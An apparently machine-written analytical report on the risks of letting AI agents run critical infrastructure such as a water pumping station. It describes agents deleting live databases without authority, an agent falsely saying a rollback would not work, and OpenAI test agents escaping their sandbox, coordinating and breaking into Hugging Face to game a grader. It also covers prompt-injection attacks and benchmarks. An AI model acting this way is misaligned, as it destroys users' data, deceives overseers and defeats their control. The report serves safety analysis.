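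METR published another update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Much of the pumping agent's work would also need judgement, since no automatic test can settle whether a request for more pressure should outweigh a warning about a clamp.

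Results from real work are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Monitoring training runs is the closer of the two to monitoring an industrial plant, and agents failed at about one in five of those tasks.

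Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Forecasters use benchmarks to derive horizons of several hours, which Naam concludes are more than 30 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time. Naam accepts this but points out that it doesn't explain the whole difference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

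METR's time horizon uses human time to measure a task's difficulty, so it doesn't show how long an agent can safely run. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A day at the pumping station can't be counted as 1,440 very short tasks in the same way, because each decision changes the tank level and adds to the record that the next prompt contains. A test of single decisions would never show an instruction dropping out of that record, so a trial of the agent would have to run long enough for that to happen.

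### One model at many sites

Suppose the neighbouring town, whose network could supply water in an emergency, installs the same agent. If the two agents fail independently, each in one action in 10,000, both take an unsafe action in the same minute about once in 190 years. If every failure has a cause that affects both, they fail together about 53 times a year. The actual rate would fall between these, depending on what the sites share. A new version of the model could change the behaviour of both agents overnight, and a regional notice with misleading wording would reach them at the same time. Either could leave the neighbour less able to supply water when the town needs it.

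Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, studied a related question with a simulated electricity market in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), a working paper without formal peer review. "AI" in their simulation is a rule that lets an operator consider every available action, while operators without AI consider only small changes from their current one. The simulation does not include a language model.

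The players are generators, which pay to produce power, and companies that buy power for groups of consumers. All of them lose when supply and demand don't match. In each round the program picks one operator at random, and unless a simulated network fault has cut it off, that operator chooses action $a_i$ with probability

$$\Pr(a_i) = \frac{\exp[T\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i})]}{\sum_{a' \in A_i} \exp[T\,u_i(a', a_{-i})]}$$

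Here $u_i$ is the operator's payoff, $a_{-i}$ is the others' actions, and $A_i$ is the set of actions the operator can consider. A high $T$ makes the best action very likely, but a bad one always has a small probability. Operators without AI choose from a smaller set of nearby actions instead of $A_i$.

The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting. They tracked total welfare, which combines all the players' payoffs and has its best value near zero.

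| Operators with AI | What happened to total welfare |
|---|---|
| One of each kind | Rose slowly and stayed near the best value |
| Three of each kind | Rose faster and stayed near the best value |
| Six, ten or twelve of each kind | Rose fastest, but a growing number of runs then fell towards about −4.5 million |
| AI operators restricted to small changes | Settled at about −970,000 |

The decline begins when an operator with AI happens to choose a bad action far from its current one. The next operator may be the wrong kind to compensate, may be unable to move far enough, or may make its own mistake. Operators without AI also choose badly at times, but they move in small steps that others can easily offset. Restricting the AI operators to small steps prevented the decline, but the results were worse than those of the best unrestricted settings, which averaged around −15,000.

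In the model, operators without AI simply have fewer actions to choose from. The model does not represent them as confused, although RAND's later popular account said they "struggled to make sense of" the others' unexpected moves. Calling some operators AI also overstates AI's role in the decline. When the researchers reproduced the original game, in which every operator can consider every action and none is called AI, many runs fell to the same low level and never recovered. Three other advantages they gave to AI operators (more frequent decisions, fewer disconnections and a stronger tendency to pick the best action) caused no comparable decline.

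Tapia and colleagues caution that their results apply to one algorithm and one grid model that omits overloaded lines and cascading blackouts. The simulation is still relevant to an agent allowed to set a pump anywhere between 0 and 110 litres per second, because it shows how a rare bad choice can do lasting damage when the range of actions is wide. It doesn't cover the danger of a shared model. The simulated operators make their random choices separately and one at a time, but a hundred utilities using the same agent could all make the same bad choice in the same minute.

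## How can false data or hostile text steer an agent?

Anyone who can write text that an agent reads may be able to steer it, because the model may treat that text as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Suppose the harness at the pumping station copies messages from the public into the prompt so that the agent can respond to requests like the fire brigade's. A stranger writes that the pump must run at 5 litres per second until evening because of repairs. If the model complies on a morning when demand is high, the tank could run dry, even though the stranger has no password and has never connected to the utility's network.

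### Why models confuse instructions with data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that asks for a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

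A language model has no separate input for data, so the stranger's message reaches it in the same text as the standing instructions. For this reason, David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate the database attack.

Developers try to separate instructions from outside text by putting labels around that text and training models to give priority to the developer's instructions. This makes attacks harder, but Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that such labels don't reliably stop models from confusing the two, and that nobody yet knows a robust defence.

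*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 worked, or about 3%. Every model was misled at least some of the time, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better.

A loop gives a hostile message more chances. Because each prompt includes the past hour of the record, a message that arrives at 06:00 appears in about 60 prompts. If the model had an independent 0.5% chance of obeying it each time, the chance that it would obey at least once would be

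$$1 - 0.995^{60} \approx 0.26$$

At 8.5% per reading, the chance would be over 99%. The real figures are probably lower, because a model that ignores a message once is likely to ignore it again.

If the model mentions the message in a closing note, the note stays in the record for another hour and looks like the agent's own conclusion.

Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a demonstration in which a hidden instruction persisted in a user's workspace. Researchers hid it in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened a video call and streamed video from the user's camera.

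### What an agent in a control room reads

| Material | Who can write in it | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Work orders | Staff, contractors, sometimes customers | The notice about the closed main |
| Alarm notes | Operators on earlier shifts, the agent itself | A remark that the low-level alarm is faulty |
| Vendor manuals and advisories | Equipment makers, and anyone who can imitate them | A new limit on pump starts per hour |
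| Retrieved records | Everyone whose text ever reached the archive | A report on last winter's burst main |

Much of this material is supposed to change what the agent does. If a utility told the model to ignore every instruction in a work order, it would lose the main reason for using a language model. So the model has to judge whether the sender is entitled to give the instruction, but the wording of a message can't prove who wrote it.

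### False readings and failed sensors

An agent can also go wrong without reading any hostile instruction. Suppose an intruder on the SCADA server changes the reported tank level from 2.60 to 4.40 metres. The model slows the pump, which would be correct if the tank were nearly full.

A faulty sensor can have the same effect without an attacker. If the level sensor drifts upward by a centimetre a day, it reads 0.8 metres too high after 80 days, and an agent that holds the displayed level at 2.5 metres keeps the actual level at 1.7. If the low-level alarm uses the same sensor, it will sound when the actual level is 0.7 metres instead of 1.5.

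Training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't help with either problem, because a false number contains no instruction. The agent or the harness has to compare the number with other measurements. The level can change only as fast as the flows allow:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}}{A}$$

A jump of 1.8 metres in one minute would take 3,000 litres per second, and the pump delivers at most 110, so this check would expose the crude falsification. It would miss an intruder who changed the level slowly and altered the flow readings to match. It would also miss the drift, because a centimetre a day is one cubic metre of water, while a 1% error in a flow meter reading 55 litres per second adds up to nearly 48 cubic metres a day. To detect the drift, somebody would have to install a second level sensor or measure the depth by hand.

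*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested how agents handle false data on a simulated power grid with 26 solar installations. The grid operator limits how much power the installations export, because too much pushes the voltage above its safe range. The agent received a request to relax the limit and could approve all or part of it, reject it or pass it to a person. It could also read smart meters that the simulated attacker couldn't alter.

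The table shows how many unsafe requests ended in a voltage violation when three Claude models decided without any outside check.

| Problem | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified solar readings | 0 of 58 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 58 |
| Falsified readings and a note that checking was unnecessary | 2 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| Honest error in the grid's records | 4 of 23 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

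A simple script that trusted the readings approved every unsafe request in the first row. The agents usually checked the smart meters without being told to, noticed the higher voltages and did not approve the requests. The note made them less likely to do this. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the voltage would rise most.

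The honest error was a record that put a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the separate conductors that carry the power. Smart meters were less useful here because their records had the same wrong labels. A check outside the model can also fail if it relies on the same evidence that misled the agent.

These results on falsified readings are encouraging, but the samples are small, and the differences between the models could be due to chance. The agents also had a clearly labelled, independent source of measurements, which many plants would first have to install. Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68 to 76% of the power that was safely available even when nothing was wrong.

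### Hostile conversation in a simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could talk a team of agents into an unsafe state over several messages. The same language model plays all five roles on the team: a senior operator in command, one operator each for the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator and a safety adviser. Fixed rules classify each proposed action by seriousness, and serious actions need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human.

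The attacker is another language model. It can pose as an outsider, a manager or an equipment supplier, or speak through a compromised assistant that the team consults. It sends up to ten messages and receives a short summary of the effect after each one. Its methods include claiming false authority, inventing urgency and gradually building trust.

The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them, so no model has to judge whether an answer sounds harmful. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. They also ran 574 sessions of newly generated attacks against each of two models.

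| Model playing the operators | Safety function lost, recorded attacks | Safety function lost, new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | – |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | – |

Claude Haiku did best against the recorded attacks but worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new ones. Recordings can't respond to what the operators say the way a live attacker can. The selection of recordings may have lowered the rates further, because it excluded sessions with fewer than three hostile messages, and almost all losses occurred within the first three. The lower rates are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

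Fifty of the 149 recordings defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues infer that different models have different weaknesses and that a panel of them, each with a veto, might be safer than any one alone. But the result is close to what chance would produce. If the models failed independently at the rates in the table, about 55 recordings would defeat at least one of them and almost certainly none would defeat all four. Independent failures would still make a panel useful, though an attacker who knew about it could write messages aimed at every member.

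The defences worked better for GPT-5.4 mini than for Claude Haiku. With ten optional layers of rules switched on, including checks on senders' identities, GPT-5.4 mini's losses fell from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. In one configuration, adding the safety adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 15 of 72 sessions to one, but Claude Haiku's rose from 24 to 31. In the logs, Claude Haiku's adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the other adviser vetoed. The increases for Claude Haiku are small enough to be chance, so they don't prove that the defences did harm. But because a safeguard can work well with one model and give no visible benefit with another, a utility would have to test its safeguards again whenever its supplier changed the model.

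The simulation reduces a reactor to 14 variables and a set of rules, and Lee and colleagues caution that it tests how agents coordinate under attack, not reactor physics. It has no human crew, and the experiments cover only normal operation and a small coolant leak. The main results aren't compared with attack-free sessions, so they don't show how often the agents would lose a safety function without an attack. All four models are smaller than their developers' strongest models. The percentages still show that dividing the work among five agents with separate roles doesn't by itself stop hostile messages from getting through, but they don't measure the chance that an attack would endanger a real plant.

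### Should an agent that reads outside text control anything?

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, advises against using agents in critical infrastructure. Its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov showed that Claude Code and Codex, when asked to check somebody else's software for security flaws, could be led to run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates their report to 8 July 2026 and lists Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among the models involved.

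The institute recommends that no agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach a security-critical environment. It applies the same rule to agents whose output informs safety-critical decisions, which would rule out even an agent that reads public messages and only recommends a set-point. It expects that restricting autonomy will not be enough because the weakness is in the model's design, and it doubts that hurried human reviewers would catch the resulting errors.

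David C agrees about the weakness but thinks careful design can make some uses acceptable. He endorses the rule that a model should have no more privileges than a person while it processes that person's text. For example, an agent that reads messages from the public shouldn't have access to `set_pump_flow`, because members of the public may not set the pump. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) similarly recommends splitting a task into stages with different permissions and accepting text only from a list of approved sources.

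At the station, one agent without tools could read incoming notices and fill in a form with the name of the main, the hours of the closure and the maximum flow. The harness would reject any entry outside its permitted range. A second agent would control the pump and see only the readings and completed forms, so the wording of the notices would never reach it.

The stranger could still send a false notice with a plausible flow limit. It would pass through the form, and the second agent would obey it. Rescorla calls defences that restrict a compromised model's actions a partial solution because they can block a forbidden action but can't correct a corrupted judgement. The utility would need to confirm each notice with the contractor by phone before the second agent received it.

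The case for separating privileges rests mostly on how the software works. A model with no route to the pump's controls can't change the pump's speed, whatever it reads. The case for filtering hostile phrases is weaker because, as David C points out, attackers can reword a message in endless ways. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

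This evidence supports the institute's rule for an agent that both reads outside text and sets the pump, but it doesn't justify banning every use at a utility. The institute demonstrated its attack on programming agents that could run commands. An agent that has no access to the plant and drafts replies to billing questions for a clerk to send could do much less damage. The two-agent design falls between these cases, and its safety would depend more on the phone call and the limits in the form than on the model's ability to recognise an attack.

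## What happened when organisations let agents change live systems without approval?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the live databases of two companies and, according to press reports, part of an Amazon cloud service. Each agent was doing ordinary work with more access than the work required, and no software outside the model stopped it. No attacker had misled the agents. None of the three cases involved a physical process such as pumping water.

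### Why organisations remove approval

Cognizant, a consultancy that builds AI systems for energy, transport and telecoms operators, says that within a year its clients went from wanting an assistant to asking whether a system can act safely at 3 a.m. without waking anyone.

Agents appeal to organisations partly because they are fast. When a fault passes from the control room to a field team and then to customer service, each handover takes time and loses information. Cognizant argues that a problem somebody could have contained in minutes then ends in complaints and a report to the regulator. Cognizant's *Agentic future* also cites the cost of staff, since a telecoms company needs three shifts to watch its network around the clock. Deutsche Telekom has an agent that looks for faults in its mobile network and can start to act on them itself. A board member called it a step towards "autonomous,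 self-healing networks".

The number of requests matters too. According to Cognizant, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes a week that contain no human-written code. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take more than five people working full time.

Waiting for approval can be dangerous. When firefighters open hydrants, the tank at the pumping station can reach its lower limit in about 21 minutes. An on-call operator who needs half an hour to wake up, log in and read the request would approve it too late.

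Cognizant sells such systems, and its 3 a.m. scenes are set in April 2027, so they describe a product it hopes to build, not a proven one. Under its proposal, fixed tests would still decide whether a change may go live, and people would still sign off major changes. But the timetable is short. For up to three weeks the agents only recommend actions, and from the fourth week they carry out low-risk actions that somebody has approved in advance, each with a plan for undoing it.

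A three-week trial may be too short. If a control room has five incidents a night, the trial covers about 105. Even if the agent handles every one safely, the true share of unsafe actions could still be nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent, and the agent deleted the app's database. Lemkin invests in software companies and founded SaaStr, a community for people who run them. SaaStr later published its own account of how the deletion happened.

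The agent could reach live data because Replit used one database for both development, where the code changes constantly, and production, the version that real users depend on. Lemkin had not realised this. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text given to the model. SaaStr says that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

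When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that erased records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He recovered the data anyway, according to an article Fortune (2025) published on 23 July, five days after he announced the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation (NDTV, 2025). Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, though this change was still in beta at the time, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. Replit also announced a mode that lets the agent plan but not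 change anything. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

SaaStr accuses the agent of lying about the rollback and trying to hide the deletion. The Stack (2025) notes that Replit's documentation already described the rollback function, but by SaaStr's account the agent had no access to that documentation, so the model may have produced a plausible answer without having any information about the question. Lemkin considered both explanations, according to Fortune. Either way, he would have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

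The accounts also differ on who recovered the data and how serious the failure was. Fortune says that Lemkin recovered it manually. The Spanish university blog *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article, based on an interview with Masad, that credits Replit with the recovery and denies that the incident was a "catastrophic software failure".

### Kiro, December 2025

Amazon's engineers use the company's programming agent, Kiro, on its cloud service, AWS. On 20 February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December after engineers let Kiro make certain changes. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and AWS has not published its internal report.

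Kiro's access depended on a role, a set of permissions that AWS attaches to a user or program. Amazon says someone had misconfigured this role. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company adds that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

It is less clear which approval was missing. Capacity quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it may take. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, says that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people but that the agent had its operator's permissions. The Stack quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If that is right, the engineers on duty decided to let it act, but they may have turned off the authorisation request,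 approved it without a close look, or used a role that bypassed the second reviewer, and these possibilities call for different remedies.

Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Afterwards, the company made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

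Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "not AI", and argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any tool or with manual work. This explains well why the deletion was possible, but not why anyone or anything chose to delete the environment, and Amazon never says in its reply what Kiro did. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026) reports that AWS has since confirmed the deletion. Amazon also told reporters that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this against its internal records.

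The Financial Times also described a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes an earlier, narrower answer from Amazon, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something failed elsewhere in the company, but that is too uncertain to count as a case. The December interruption, the faulty role and the involvement of an AI tool are well established, but the account of the deletion relies mainly on anonymous sources.

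### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted production data at PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day.

The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane didn't know it could also delete live data.

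Railway kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but it had designed its programming interface to delete them immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane says that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands, but he doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running a command. It is therefore unclear from his account whether anyone at PocketOS had switched off an approval step.

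The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume and the backups stored on it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, fits the events, but the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question, so the record of the request is much better evidence.

On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The latest backup that PocketOS could use was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. It had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted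 company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, also reports that both companies confirmed the recovery.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which contradicts Crane on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives access to everything, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, some of which cover a single project, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disaster recovery, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. This made little difference to the rental firms on Saturday, because nobody could confirm that a usable copy existed.

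Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups, and it promises to make the choice of token clearer. Abdelwahab also recommends a connection that Railway built for AI tools, with short-lived credentials and a predefined set of tools. He claims that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS found a credential on the disk and sent its request directly, and an agent with a well-designed connection could do the same if such a credential were still there.

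PocketOS's recovery doesn't guarantee that other deleted data can be restored. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same help after a command inside a database erased its contents. The customer was told that the two situations were very different. The agent at PocketOS had deleted the whole storage volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot when that happens.

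### Later reports and false leads

Evidence for later cases is weaker. In September 2026 a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds with a cleanup script it had written. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The files belonged to one person's project, which lacked proper backups. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server, but the "reportedly" in its title is a reason for caution.

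People also blame agents for failures that had other causes. The website Downdetector logged 6.4 million reports of outages in the United States in one week of November 2026, when Microsoft, the FAA and the bank Chase all had trouble, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) concludes that the outages were probably unconnected. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its outage. According to *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (IBTimes UK, 2026), the company traced it to a software defect from July, exposed when a routine switch sent extra traffic to servers already short of capacity.

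Another outage that week resembles the Replit case. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* reports that Workday, which runs personnel systems for thousands of employers, was testing its backup site when services there connected to production databases. Workday shut customers out while it checked the data. Its explanation doesn't mention an agent. Amazon is therefore right that organisations can confuse test and live systems, or grant excessive permissions, without AI being involved.

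### Which checks were missing?

| Check | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system out of reach during test or development work | Missing | Not public | Missing: the token reached both |
| Permissions no wider than the task | Missing | Missing, according to Amazon | Missing |
| Enforced approval before a deletion | Missing: the freeze was only text | Disputed | Missing at Railway, unknown in Cursor |
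| Time to cancel a deletion | None reported | Not public | Missing in the programming interface, present on the website |
| A usable copy of the data | Present, though the agent denied it | Not public | Present, though PocketOS didn't know |
| Time to recover | About five days at most | 13 hours, according to press reports | About three days |

Excessive permissions are the only gap common to all three cases, and in each case the people in charge were mistaken about them. Lemkin thought he had a separate development database, the AWS engineer's role allowed more than expected, and Crane thought his token could only manage web addresses. Nobody had knowingly accepted the risk of an agent deleting live data. Asking staff what an agent can reach may produce the same wrong answers. An organisation would learn more by trying a forbidden action with the agent's own credentials, on a system where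 the attempt can do no harm.

An approval step might have prevented some of the damage, but only if the reviewer could see what the action would do. Railway's deletion request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. An engineer who saw only that string and believed the agent was working in staging might well have approved it. Tired reviewers miss even clearer warnings. A token that worked only in staging would have made the request fail whether or not anyone was paying attention.

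### Why these cases give no failure rate

All three cases became public because the people involved spoke about them. Lemkin and Crane each posted about their losses to a large audience, and Amazon's employees spoke to a newspaper. A company that restored its data over a weekend would have little reason to publish anything, and a utility might have security reasons not to.

The three known cases imply about six such deletions in total if half become public, or about 300 if one in a hundred does. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of actions that agents took on live systems, which nobody publishes. There is no matching count for agents that did need approval, or for engineers working without an agent. The cases show that these failures can happen, but not how much more often they happen when an organisation removes approval.

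Larger collections also come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but its publisher, Cyera, sells data security. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey that appears to come from Dataiku, which sells AI software. "Gone rogue" could mean a badly worded e-mail or a deleted database, so the survey's figure can't be compared with the documented cases.

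Collections can also copy errors from the press. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces an article that dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25". April 25 was a Saturday, and Crane's account points to the 24th.

### From databases to pumps

No confirmed case at a power company, waterworks, hospital or telecoms operator appears to be public. This is weak evidence of safety, because few of them are known to let language models control equipment, and those that do may not report failures.

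Operational technology has almost the same problem with permissions. Suppose the pumping station's agent needs approval to open the valve to the neighbouring town, but can also run commands on the SCADA server, where an engineer once saved her password in a maintenance script. The agent could then use her password to open the valve without going through the approval step. Railway's 48-hour delay failed in the same way, because it protected only the website.

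An engineer could also confuse test and live systems. If she means to test new instructions on a simulated tank but leaves the real PLC's address in the harness, her test will move real water. If the agent then reports that nobody can restart the pump by hand, an operator should go to the pump and try.

A hosting company's ways of recovering from an agent's mistake are much less likely to work for a utility. A hosting company can delay every deletion by two days because keeping the deleted volume costs little, but a utility can't wait two days to change a set-point when the town needs water now. It also can't restore a burst main from a copy, and the town may be without water while the utility replaces the pipe.

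In some respects, though, mistakes are easier to contain in physical equipment than in a database. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to erase everything it could reach. At the pumping station, if an agent enters a set-point of 5 instead of 55, about 45 minutes pass before the low-level alarm, and the float switch works regardless of what credentials the agent finds. These protections vary by plant and wouldn't help against a pressure wave.

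The three agents were also doing programming or maintenance jobs for engineers who could stop them. None ran a plant for months, so the cases provide little evidence about errors that build up slowly in an agent's record.

A deleted database can still interrupt a physical service. The rental firms had all their cars on that Saturday morning but couldn't tell who had booked them. If an agent erased the water utility's maintenance records, the pumps would keep working, but the operators might not know which main had a temporary clamp on it.

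## What do the unattended test runs of 2026 show, and is the model or the loop to blame?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. The engineers at Amazon and PocketOS had been working alongside a single agent, whereas OpenAI had started tens of thousands of loops at once, some of which ran for days. People have since argued about whether the fault lay in how OpenAI trained the model or in leaving such loops unattended at all.

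### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network.

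Many of the tasks have no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks concluded that its bug couldn't reveal the flag. It had noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, where it could create folders, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

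Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

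Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. Much of their work over the next days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was aimed at getting past this check, although OpenAI's version of the test did not have one.

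### The attack and the missed warnings

The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used the credentials to look for data about ExploitGym and its grader. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets, and another then ran its own commands there. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

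They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also downloaded four private code repositories. It took them less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and reported the break-in to the police and the public three days later, without knowing whose they were. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its technical account, Hugging Face concluded that a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses but would have been slower (summarised in Willison, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break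 things".

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note in Artifactory during training, asking other agents for a file | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | One team noticed the messages and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary |
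| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found a break-in, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | No response reported |
| 19 and 20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The agents therefore had internet access for twelve days after the rebuild, and nearly ten weeks passed between the first note and the end of the tests. The people who handled the failure in early July didn't know about the message board and erased it only as a side effect of rebuilding the store.

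OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system wasn't running on these tests. An earlier alert might have helped, but people received the 27 June alert and let the run continue.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

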